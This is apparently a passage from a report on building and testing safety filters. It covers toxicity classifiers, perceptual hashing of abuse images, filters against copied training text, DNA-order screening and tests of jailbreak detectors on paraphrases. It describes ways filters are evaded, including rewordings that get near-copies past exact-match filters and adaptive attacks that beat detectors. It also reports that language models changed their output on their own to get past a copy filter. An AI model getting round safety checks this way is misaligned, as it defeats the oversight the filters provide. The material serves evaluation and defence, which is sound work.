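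A classifier that can't understand a language may have a low false-positive rate in it simply because it flags almost nothing. Perspective gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful sentences and harmless ones that resembled them. The systems were less accurate than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The researchers warn that if a test counts only false positives, the language a system understands worst can appear to be the one it treats most fairly. An operator should measure both missed harm and false alarms separately for each language.

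### Writing about harm without promoting it

An article about preventing suicide shares many words with one that encourages it. In a study of web data, Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft called a page "toxic" if it promoted a harm and "topical" if it only discussed one, as a news report on a riot or a guide to recovering from an eating disorder would. Between 2.1% and 4.1% of the content in the web collections they examined was toxic, and between 3.4% and 10.6% was topical. A filter that can't separate the two could remove more content that discusses harm than content that promotes it.

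Two experts labelled 491 pages for a test. The team split each page into 500-character pieces, ran Perspective on each piece, and used the highest score for the page, with a threshold tuned for this task. Perspective caught 51% of the toxic pages with a precision of 80%. Some misses were to be expected because the toxic pages included conspiracy theories and advice on crime, which Jigsaw had not designed Perspective to find.

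GPT-4o, acting as a judge with detailed instructions, caught 79% with a precision of 87%, but it had trouble with news reports that quoted hateful statements without endorsing them. A victim who quotes an abuser's words could easily set off a false alarm in the same way. The overall precision figures don't show how often either tool flagged pages about suicide prevention, which the team mentions only as an example.

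### Removing toxic text from training data

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind described filtering language models' training data with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 survey covers 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. They tested Perspective itself in 83, used it to study online discussion in 50, and critiqued it in 18.

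Filtering does more damage if the losses fall mainly on one kind of text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined twelve open collections of training data, in which African American Language made up as little as 0.007% of the documents. Most of the toxicity, language and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep text in mainstream white English than text in African American Language. A small extra loss matters more when the data contains so little of a dialect.

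Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied text about people rather than by them. In five samples of about 100,000 web pages each, they identified people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions of these people each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for some ethnic minorities in Western countries.

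| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Small classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, an open classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

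The small classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men. Perspective removed mentions of the groups at almost equal rates, mainly because it removed very little at this threshold. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor. A developer may well want to exclude pornography, so some of the difference between men and women may be intentional.

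The largest effect came from a quality filter, which developers use to select text that resembles Wikipedia. It removed far more mentions than any toxicity filter did, and mentions of men fell more than mentions of women. It kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged, so it would be a poor substitute for them.

These figures can't show whether toxicity filtering harms minorities, because people with Wikidata entries are not typical members of any group, and a sentence about a famous woman may contain no dialect. Filtering training data can also unintentionally make models worse at recognising toxic text, as Longpre and colleagues found in a 2024 study that Stranisci and Hardmeier cite.

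When researchers also use Perspective to grade the finished model, Perspective's mistakes become harder to notice. Suppose it wrongly gives a dialect high toxicity scores, and a developer removes much of that dialect from the training data. The model will then rarely write in the dialect, and partly for that reason, Perspective will give its answers low toxicity scores and the model will appear safer. Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop in their survey and support it with qualitative evidence, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

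### A classifier that changes without notice

A developer who uses a classifier over the internet doesn't control when it changes. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time but gave users no way to stay on an older version. It announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce all of them.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences. Its creators chose the sentences in 2020 so that a quarter fell into each of four ranges of Perspective score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, only 5% were still in the top range, from 0.75 to 1. A gate with a threshold of 0.75 would have flagged 25% of the sentences in 2020 and 5% of the same sentences in 2023.

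The collection contained many sentences chosen for their high scores. Some of those scores were probably too high by chance, and almost any retraining would have lowered them. Perspective had therefore not necessarily become five times more lenient on ordinary traffic. Even so, a developer with a fixed threshold would have had no warning that the filter's behavior had changed.

The changes also disrupted comparisons between language models. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, has each model continue 1,000 prompts five times and uses Perspective to calculate what share of the results is toxic. HELM kept each model's scores from when the model was added, so it compared some models' old scores with other models' new ones. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts. Of 37 models, 13 got a different result and 24 changed rank, though HELM had been running for only about six months.

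OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because the toxic share of its text fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. This small drop moved it 12 places because many models had nearly the same score. After the rescoring, less than two percentage points separated 17th place from 34th. The top models, most of them from Cohere, where the researchers worked, hardly moved. HELM's old ranking was therefore unreliable for small differences between models, but it still distinguished the top models from the others.

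Researchers developing ways to make models less toxic faced a more serious problem, because many copied older results instead of rescoring the texts. One method, UDDIA, had a published toxicity score of 33.2%, but the same texts scored 23.6% a few months later. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with the published figure would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from changes in Perspective.

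Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A safety gate's operator could likewise rescore a fixed set of a few hundred harmful and harmless messages every day. If the scores change, the operator knows the classifier has changed and can adjust the threshold before users or reviewers notice.

Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, and it offers users no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to check an old score or rescore an old text, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

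A threshold set for Perspective won't carry over to a replacement. Until Perspective closes, an operator can score the same recent traffic with both tools and see which messages they treat differently. The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify, which its makers trained on Jigsaw's public data. An operator can keep a copy of it, so it won't change or disappear, but it has biases similar to Perspective's. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

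OpenAI's free moderation service would again make the operator dependent on a single company. Hartmann and colleagues criticise it because the model behind its "latest" label can change. Becker and colleagues avoided this by requesting a dated version, and a developer who uses the service as a gate should do the same. This prevents the model from changing without notice for as long as OpenAI keeps that version available.

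### Moderating comments with a person in charge

Perspective had strengths in its original job, comment moderation. On a newspaper's website, an insulting comment is itself the harm moderators want to stop, so they need much the same judgement that the raters made. The New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems. Perspective did poorly at detecting hate speech in realistic tests, but better than the models academic researchers had built. In HateCheck, it also made fewer kinds of mistake than the open models.

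Jigsaw published training data, model descriptions and its own bias tests for Perspective, which made faults easier to find. The amount of criticism can make Perspective look worse than its competitors. Hartmann and colleagues, who are among Perspective's sharpest critics, warn that the lack of similar evidence about closed competitors doesn't mean those are better.

A human moderator can make up for much of what the score leaves out by reading the whole conversation, recognising a joke between friends, or seeing that someone is quoting an insult to object to it. The classifier then only has to rank comments for review, and a false alarm wastes a few seconds of the moderator's time.

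Human review doesn't remove the bias completely. If a website holds every high-scoring comment until a moderator has read it, people who write in African American English will wait longer than others, even if the moderator approves every comment. Moderators who read only high-scoring comments will also miss polite threats. A website can limit both problems by publishing most comments immediately and having moderators check a random sample of low-scoring ones.

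A toxicity classifier could help stop the school chemistry chatbot from insulting pupils in its answers. The developer would still need a different filter for requests about poisons and explosives.

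## Matching against lists of known items

A list-based filter looks only for copies of items that people have already judged harmful. Unlike a toxicity classifier, it doesn't judge new material. Keyword blocklists, which some services use as a first stage, are the simplest example. For images, developers compare hashes, and the result depends on how similar two files must be to count as copies.

### Exact hashes

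An exact hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. MD5, a common method, turns "hello" into a 32-character string beginning 5d41402a, and "Hello" into one beginning 8b1a9953. The gate computes the hash of each new file, looks it up in a table of hashes of known files, and acts only if it finds a match. Two different files practically never have the same hash by accident, so the operator doesn't need to choose a threshold.

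But as the capital H shows, the smallest change produces a completely different hash. A photograph saved as a PNG instead of a JPEG can look identical, but its exact hash won't match. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by researchers from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, reports that such changes are common and that file-sharing services often make them automatically. When software fails to recognise a copy of an abuse image, another officer has to look at it. The researchers conservatively estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of these repeat exposures a year in Australia.

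### How PDQ fingerprints a picture

A perceptual hash is computed from what a picture looks like instead of from its bytes. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, an explanation from the UK's communications regulator, describes a simple version that records whether each part of a picture is brighter or darker than the average. PDQ, the open tool that Facebook released in 2019, looks for broad patterns of light and dark across the whole picture. pkg.go.dev's *PDQ* (2026), the documentation for a version in the programming language Go, lists the steps:

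1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to shades of grey.
3. Smooth it and shrink it again, to 64 by 64 pixels.
4. Measure how strongly each of 256 broad wave patterns appears in it.
5. Compare each of the 256 measurements with their median, and write 1 if it is higher and 0 if it isn't.

The result is a hash of 256 bits. Recompressing a picture mostly changes fine detail, which the smoothing removes, so the hash hardly changes.

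The software compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their hashes differ. This count is called the *Hamming distance*. The table shows an invented example with eight measurements instead of 256. The median is 50 for all three pictures.

| Picture | Measurements | Hash | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90, 20, 70, 10, 80, 30, 52, 48 | 10101010 | 0 |
| Recompressed copy | 91, 19, 70, 11, 79, 30, 49, 51 | 10101001 | 2 |
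| Unrelated picture | 20, 80, 60, 10, 30, 90, 70, 40 | 01100110 | 4 |

A cut-off of 2 would match the copy and reject the unrelated picture, but eight bits are far too few for a real gate. Only 70 possible hashes have four 1s and four 0s, and 17 of them are within two bits of the original, so about a quarter of unrelated pictures would match by chance.

With 256-bit hashes, unrelated pictures are unlikely to match by chance. Their hashes differ at about 128 positions on average, and Meta recommends treating two pictures as a match if their hashes differ at 31 or fewer. Dalins and colleagues used a limit of 30, which is almost the same rule because the number of differing positions is nearly always even. Half of the measurements are above the median, so a good hash has equally many 1s and 0s, and if one bit changes from 1 to 0, another must change from 0 to 1.

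PDQ also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100. A nearly blank picture scores close to zero because it contains too little detail for a reliable hash, and Meta recommends discarding hashes that score below 50. Different versions of the software can produce slightly different hashes for the same picture, according to the documentation for another Go version on pkg.go.dev. An operator that gets its list from another organisation should therefore check that some known pictures match before relying on the list.

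### What a wider cut-off costs

At the recommended setting, PDQ reliably recognises copies that look the same as the original. Dalins and colleagues took 225,887 images from ten police investigations and converted each to a randomly chosen file format. PDQ matched 99.96% of the copies to their originals, and about 95% had identical hashes. Hashing took less than a tenth of a second for most images on a laptop, though MD5 was about four times faster.

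A much stricter cut-off would miss many ordinary copies. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, tested PDQ and five other hashes on photographs from Flickr. A cut-off of zero, which requires identical PDQ hashes, would have found only 1.6% of the copies enlarged by half. For small thumbnails made by Windows, a cut-off of 18 would have found about half. The recommended 31 would have found about 96%, assuming the distances follow a bell curve.

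Research on altered images has found that every perceptual hash tested misses some copies that a person would recognise at once.

Widening the cut-off catches more of these copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used a cut-off of about 83 bits to catch more copies, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) estimates how many false matches wide cut-offs would cause on WhatsApp, assuming its users share 4.5 billion images a day and the list contains 100,000 hashes. The last column of the table is based on the reviewing speed assumed earlier, 500 items per person per day.

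| PDQ cut-off | False matches per day | Share of all images | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | About 1 million | 0.02% | 2,000 |
| 85 | About 130 million | 2.9% | 260,000 |
| 90 | About 1.6 billion | 36% | 3.2 million |

Raising the cut-off from 70 to 85 produces 130 times as many false matches. Under the estimate's assumption that one image in ten million is illegal, there would be 450 illegal images a day. Even if the gate caught all of them at a cut-off of 70, reviewers would see more than 2,000 harmless images for each illegal one.

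Most false matches at a cut-off of 70 occur because real photographs have things in common, such as a face in the middle or a bright sky above a dark foreground. If the bits of unrelated hashes were independent coin tosses, that cut-off would produce about 60 false matches a day instead of a million. McKeown and Buchanan compared some 50 million random pairs of photographs, and the closest pair of PDQ hashes differed by only ten bits. Coin tosses would practically never produce hashes that close, so the two photographs were probably near-duplicates. An operator should measure false matches on its own users' pictures, because a collection of passport photographs will produce more than a collection of holiday snaps.

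As with the codebook of jailbreaks, a longer list also produces more false alarms. They are rare, but a list twice as long produces roughly twice as many.

Some hashing methods are unsuitable whatever the cut-off. In McKeown and Buchanan's collection of a million photographs, more than 60,000 had one of three hashes under a method called ColourHash. Another method, Wavehash, gave 5,527 photographs the same hash. PDQ never gave the same hash to more than five photographs. The researchers could not test PhotoDNA, the standard tool for finding known abuse images, because Microsoft restricts access to it. Operators who use PhotoDNA therefore have less public evidence about how well it works than those who use PDQ.

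### Why a list can't catch a new image

A newly generated abuse image has no original on any list. Unless it closely copies a listed picture, its hash will differ from each entry by about 128 bits, as an ordinary photograph's would. A cut-off of 90 bits would flag a little over a third of new abuse images, but it would flag other images at roughly the same rate, so hash matching is no better than guessing at detecting new abuse images.

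This gap matters more as image generators improve. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK-based organisation that finds abuse material and works to remove it, identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). The monthly average was therefore 2.8 times as high. IWF's count of AI-generated videos rose even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026).

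These figures show how much the IWF found, not how much exists, and they would change if more or fewer people reported images. AI-generated material is still a small share of all the abuse material the IWF handles. Lists of known images therefore remain useful, but they will miss a growing number of images the first time each one appears.

### How people find new material

New material is usually found because someone reports it. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), the IWF identified more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos from user reports in 2025. Analysts examine each item and label it AI-generated if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes.

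Such mistakes are becoming harder to find. Analysts used to recognise many generated images by their overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this stopped being a reliable sign in 2025. Analysts can identify some images as generated only because they recognise the child from earlier photographs and know that the scene never happened. The distinction between real and generated images may not matter for a gate that should block realistic abuse images of either kind, but it matters a great deal to police trying to find out whether a child is in danger.

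Children in the UK can also report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service for under-18s run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These figures include images edited without AI.

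Once an analyst has confirmed that an image is abuse material, its hash can go on a shared list. Davis and Rosen point out that a company can then search for the image by comparing hashes, without storing the original.

A list's usefulness depends on where it is applied. Checking uploads against it can stop people from resharing a generated image after someone has reported it. Checking training data can find material that has circulated for years. A list is nearly useless for checking an image generator's output, so the developer needs something else, such as a purpose-built filter on prompts and finished images.

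### Blocking copied text

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which may contain private details or copyrighted work. The obvious defence is to treat the training data as a list and block any output that copies it. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot offered such a filter, which blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a stricter filter built to test how much protection exact matching can give. MemFree stores runs of ten tokens that occur at least ten times in the training data. Before the model writes each token, the filter checks whether it would complete a stored run. If so, the filter blocks that token and the model chooses another.

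The filter stores these runs in a *Bloom filter*, a compact table that never misses an entry but occasionally reports one that isn't there. The table took up 1.6 gigabytes for about 800 gigabytes of training text. Leaving out rare runs saved most of the space, and the researchers judged this acceptable because models are most likely to memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data.

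MemFree works as designed, but it can let through text that is almost entirely copied. Suppose a filter blocks runs of five words, and the training data contains "Mix the salt and sand with water and stir well". The model has written "Mix the salt and". The filter blocks "sand", so the model writes "Sand" instead. The next four runs all include the altered word and don't match the training data, so the model can copy "with water and stir" exactly before the filter blocks "well". The model only has to change one word in five. With runs of ten tokens, up to nine tokens in ten can be identical.

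Ippolito and colleagues found that models made small changes that got text past the filter, without anyone asking them to. When the filter blocked the exact token, the models misspelled words, changed the punctuation, or wrote "&" for "and". Copilot also got past its own filter with small changes to spacing, capitalization or spelling, sometimes when the researchers had only given it a passage from public data to continue. Prompts in a slightly different style had the same effect.

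To estimate how much copying an exact filter misses, the team counted near-copies as well as exact ones. They called an output a near-copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any filter, the models produced up to twice as many near-copies as exact copies. The comparison is rough because the team chose the cut-off by looking at examples, and they warned that it could both include outputs that aren't near-copies and miss some that are.

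MemFree still made outputs much less like the original text, even for large models and for passages that occurred many times in the training data. Such a filter is worth having if the aim is to reduce long exact copies, but people shouldn't rely on it to protect secrets. A phone number is far shorter than 150 characters, so a filter like Copilot's could let one through even if the model copied it perfectly.

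A developer could block shorter runs or allow for small differences, but would then block more harmless text. Runs of three words would include many ordinary phrases, and a model could still copy two words in every three. Near-copies can also be harmless. People often want the standard wording of a software licence or a line from a famous speech, and neither kind of matching can distinguish these from a stranger's address. Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, which can recognise rewording, but these would again require the developer to choose a threshold.

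The experiments used models from 2022 and earlier, and GitHub may have changed its filter since. But without a filter, larger models in the study reproduced more of their training data than smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect bigger models to solve the problem on their own.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order check each order so that nobody can simply buy the genetic instructions for a dangerous toxin or virus. Their software compares the order with a database of known sequences of concern. It uses similarity search, which biologists developed to find related genes and proteins.

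In nature, proteins with similar sequences often share an ancestor and do similar jobs, so similarity to a known toxin is a reasonable warning sign. But sequence is not the same as function, and similarity is a less dependable guide now that AI tools can design proteins that don't closely resemble natural ones.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested the companies' screening software and found that it missed thousands of altered versions of proteins of concern. Researchers and companies then updated the software. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the study, reports that the new versions were much better at recognising altered sequences and that four DNA companies took part in the work.

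Companies have since started using updated software. This is encouraging for list matching because it shows that better comparison can close much of a gap without a completely new kind of filter. The improvement also depended on someone testing the screening before relying on it against AI-designed proteins.

Screening still needs a list after the update. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert points out that companies screen for *known* proteins of concern, and that predicting which future synthetic proteins might be dangerous remains a significant challenge. Better matching can find more relatives of a listed protein, but it can't be expected to find a harmful protein that resembles nothing on the list.

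### When a list is the right tool

In all three cases, the software measures how closely something resembles a listed item, while the harm depends on what a picture shows, what a text reveals or what a protein does. Harmful items used to resemble listed ones more often, because making a new version took effort. Generative models can now produce new versions with little effort.

A simple calculation shows how much this limits a gate. If k is the share of harmful items that are copies of something on the list, and m is the share of those copies that the gate recognises, then

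detection rate = k × m

This leaves out the few new items that match by chance. Suppose m is 99.96%, as in the police test of converted images. If nine in ten harmful uploads are copies of listed images, the gate catches about 90% of all harmful uploads. If only two in ten are copies, it catches about 20%, and perfect matching would add almost nothing. An operator with a low k needs a faster way to add new items to the list, or a different kind of filter.

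Lists work best when the harmful items are already known and people pass them on unchanged. During exams, the developer of the school chemistry chatbot could store hashes of the current exam papers and stop the chatbot from answering questions about any file that matches. An exact hash would catch the original file, and a perceptual hash would also catch a resized image of a page. Neither would catch a question that a pupil typed out, so the developer would need text matching for that.

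As Amazon's unreviewed reports showed, the operator needs to check a match before doing anything serious with it. Even a perfect match can be a false alarm if someone has put the wrong item on the list. When companies share lists, one mistaken entry can make all of them block the same innocent picture, and someone has to look at the flagged file to see the mistake because the hash alone doesn't reveal it. The chatbot's developer might delay an answer after an automatic match until a teacher has looked at the file, but shouldn't accuse a pupil of cheating based on the match alone.

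## Testing a gate on reworded and unfamiliar material

DNA companies learned that their screening missed altered sequences because researchers tested it on some. Every gate needs a test of this kind, because gates usually do best on material like that on which their makers tuned them. A sound test has six steps:

1. Choose the highest false-positive rate the service can bear, and set the threshold to meet it.
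2. Measure detection on sources that played no part in building or tuning the gate.
3. Reword harmful and harmless items alike, and count how many decisions change.
4. Add other languages, code, long documents and real traffic, with separate results for each.
5. Let testers adapt to the gate.
6. Repeat the test after every change to the gate.

### Setting the false-positive rate first

A gate that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. The tester sets the threshold on one collection of harmless items and checks it on another. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide to testing systems such as fingerprint scanners, likewise tells testers to finish adjusting thresholds before they collect data from live trials.

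The second collection is necessary because the false-positive rate can change a great deal. *SALLIE* (2026), which presents a detector for attacks in text and images, set the detector's threshold to limit false positives to 0.1%, but one version flagged 6% of the harmless text in the final test. Tehabsim and colleagues set a windowed perplexity filter to flag 5% of tidy written instructions, and it flagged 12% to 17% of real chatbot prompts.

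A threshold can also flag too few prompts on unfamiliar material. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged only 0.2% of those in an unfamiliar collection. It caught 3% of the harmful prompts there, while a threshold suited to that collection would have caught 25%.

Thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on one collection of real prompts worked better on another collection than thresholds set on tidy instructions, but they also lowered the share of attacks caught. One classifier, which reads Llama-2's internal activity, caught 95% of attacks on average with the threshold from tidy instructions, while flagging about 20% of harmless real prompts. With the threshold from real prompts, it caught 71% of attacks.

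### How many harmless items a claim needs

Suppose a gate raises no alarms on n harmless items. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Iyer (2015), a statistician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains this with the "rule of 3". If a gate raises no alarms on 3,000 items, we can be 95% confident that its alarm rate is below 0.1%, compared with below 1% if we test only 300.

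Each alarm raises the number of items needed. The table applies the same reasoning to a claimed rate below 0.1%.

| False alarms in the test | Harmless items needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 5 | About 10,500 |

A tester should plan for more than the minimum number of items, because a gate with a true rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 items without an alarm. For the chatbot service with 20 reviewers, whose limit was 0.091%, even a test with no alarms would need about 3,300 items.

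Measuring a rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Under Iyer's "rule of 30", a test needs enough items that 30 errors are expected, which puts the estimate within about 30% of the true rate with 90% confidence. For a rate of 0.1%, that means 30,000 items. The tester should fix the number of items in advance instead of continuing until 30 errors have occurred.

Both rules assume that the items are independent. A tester who rewords 150 prompts 20 times each has 3,000 texts, but if the gate treats all versions of a prompt alike, they provide no more information than 150 prompts would. A clean result then supports only a rate below 2%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error, the usual measure of a result's uncertainty. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as losing eight-ninths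 of the data.

API7's gate caught all 15 close rewordings in its test, but a sample that small only supports a detection rate above 82%. The usual textbook formula would give a margin of error of zero here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, because these still show uncertainty when every answer is right.

### Holding out whole sources

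Developers often test a classifier on a random part of the data they collected for training it. The test items then come from the same sources as the training items and share their formatting and phrasing. *When Benchmarks Lie* uses 18 collections, containing 105,000 texts, to compare this method with a stricter one, in which a classifier is trained on all the collections except one and tested on the one left out. This is repeated for each collection. A classifier that reads the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 on randomly chosen test items and 0.912 on unseen collections.

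Many of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label a text correctly by recognising its source. Another classifier, trained only to name the source, was right 96.6% of the time. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on the source did not close the gap.

The same test shows why a gate needs testing on more than one collection of harmless text. With the threshold unchanged, the classifier flagged 0.4% of the instructions in a collection called Dolly but 17.4% of ordinary business emails from the company Enron. A developer who tested an email assistant's gate only on Dolly would expect 4 false alarms per 1,000 messages but might get 174.

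Public test sets can also end up in a filter's training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten purpose-built filters on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them newly written. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones. Prior exposure to the public prompts may explain part of the gap, but many of the new prompts posed as business or research requests and may have been harder. Testing with new prompts written in the same style as the public ones would help separate these explanations.

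### Counting changed decisions

A tester can check whether a gate responds to meaning or to wording by rephrasing an item and seeing if the decision changes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this in *Guarding the Meaning* with chatbot answers and six purpose-built filters. One filter gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so it labeled the second refusal unsafe.

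The researchers had a language model reword each answer and discarded versions that changed the meaning. They then counted the answers for which at least one version got a different label. Depending on the filter, this happened to 0.06% to 0.8% of the answers confidently rated safe and 36% to 75% of those confidently rated unsafe. Ordinary rewording therefore weakened detection far more than it caused false alarms. Testing more versions can raise these rates, because one changed label is enough for an answer to count.

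Unusual styles caused many more false alarms. When the researchers used styles such as legal language and pirate talk, Llama Guard changed its label for 6.5% of the answers it had confidently rated safe, and IBM's Granite Guardian for 18.9%. Training the filters to give paraphrases consistent scores made them steadier on ordinary rewordings, but the rates for unusual styles rose to 10.0% and 26.9%. A test should therefore include styles that the filter's maker didn't use in training.

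A gate's overall rates can stay the same after rewording even when its decisions on individual items change. If the gate misses 50 harmful prompts that it used to catch and catches 50 that it used to miss, its detection rate is unchanged, but an attacker who tries both wordings gets all 100 through. A tester should report newly blocked harmless items and newly allowed harmful items separately.

It also helps to pair each harmful item with a harmless one on the same topic, as *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) did for 417 harmful prompts. A gate that reacts only to the topic will flag both.

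### An audit of five purpose-built detectors

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) tested how often five detectors flag reworded harmless prompts: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The reworded prompts were paraphrases of 150 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

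Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts, so a typical service would see lower rates, though one for toxicologists or security analysts might not.

Punjabi then recalibrated the detectors by giving each prompt its own threshold, based on paraphrases. A simple test of this kind scores a prompt and m paraphrases of it, then computes

p = (1 + number of paraphrases that score at least as high as the prompt) / (m + 1)

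The gate flags the prompt only if p is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate α. Suppose a pupil asks the school chemistry chatbot how to put out the flame on a Bunsen burner, and a detector scores the question 0.8. The detector's default threshold of 0.5 would block it. But if two of nine paraphrases score at least 0.8, then p = 3/10, and a gate with α = 10% lets the question through. The high score evidently came from the topic, since other phrasings of the question scored as high.

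The calculation controls false alarms only if a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the original with any paraphrase would leave the pattern of scores equally likely. With nine paraphrases, the original then has at most a one-in-ten chance of scoring higher than all of them, regardless of how the detector works. The assumption fails if, for example, users make spelling mistakes that raise the score and the paraphrasing model corrects them.

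Recalibration cut the false-positive rate to 11–23%, but it also cut detection on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Detection was 42% for Llama Guard 4 and 10–14% for the other four. Punjabi describes these four as near a "structural floor", presumably the rate at which the test would flag prompts by chance. They now flagged harmful prompts about as often as the difficult harmless ones, or less often.

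The four detectors may still be able to recognise harm despite this result. If the test ranks a harmful prompt against equally harmful paraphrases, a perfectly consistent detector gives them all the same high score and the original doesn't stand out. This kind of test is better at finding suspicious wording than harmful meaning. The exchangeability assumption is also doubtful in the audit, because the harmless prompts' ranks were far from evenly spread. Tied scores could explain some of this unevenness, but so could systematic differences between the prompts and their paraphrases.

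Punjabi also offers a variant, split-conformal calibration, that doesn't need new paraphrases for every prompt. Its standard form is almost the same as the usual quantile method. It sorts the scores of n harmless items from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For α = 0.1%, this takes at least 999 items. A new harmless item then has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, averaged over possible calibration samples, if it is exchangeable with the calibration items. Tidy instructions and real chatbot prompts are not exchangeable, which is why the thresholds in Tehabsim and colleagues' test failed to carry over.

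### Other languages, long documents and real traffic

An average can hide a gate's failure on a small part of its traffic. If 2% of messages are in Finnish and the gate wrongly flags 30% of them, the overall false-positive rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points, but Finnish speakers lose nearly a third of their messages. The rule of 3 applies to each group separately. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1% in each of ten languages, testers need about 3,000 harmless items per language, or 30,000 in total, even if none causes an alarm.

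To test detection, testers can translate the same harmful items into each language being tested, so that differences in the results reflect language more than subject. They should add items written by native speakers, because translations are often tidier than real messages. The test set for a coding assistant's gate also needs harmless code, including security code that mentions attacks.

For long documents, the tester can put the same harmful passage at the beginning, middle and end of a harmless text. Some tools read only the first part, and some detectors that do well on short prompts fail on long ones. The tester also needs to run the harmless text without the passage to see whether its length alone causes an alarm.

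Real traffic contains some harmful items, so someone has to read each flagged item before counting it as a false alarm. A developer with no users yet can start with public collections of chatbot prompts and repeat the test in monitoring mode after launch.

### Testers who adapt to the gate

Even a test on unseen collections measures only how a gate handles attacks that already exist. *When Benchmarks Lie* warns that its method doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt, and cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adapted attacks got past twelve recent defences. In Boreiko and colleagues' perplexity experiments, a filter almost completely stopped an attack, but stopped little of it after the attack was tuned to the filter.

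A developer can give testers the same feedback a user would get, limit their attempts, and record how many they need to get past the gate. Some testers should also know how the gate works, in case outsiders find out. The developer should then use the inputs that got through in the next round of tuning, and use new material for the final test.

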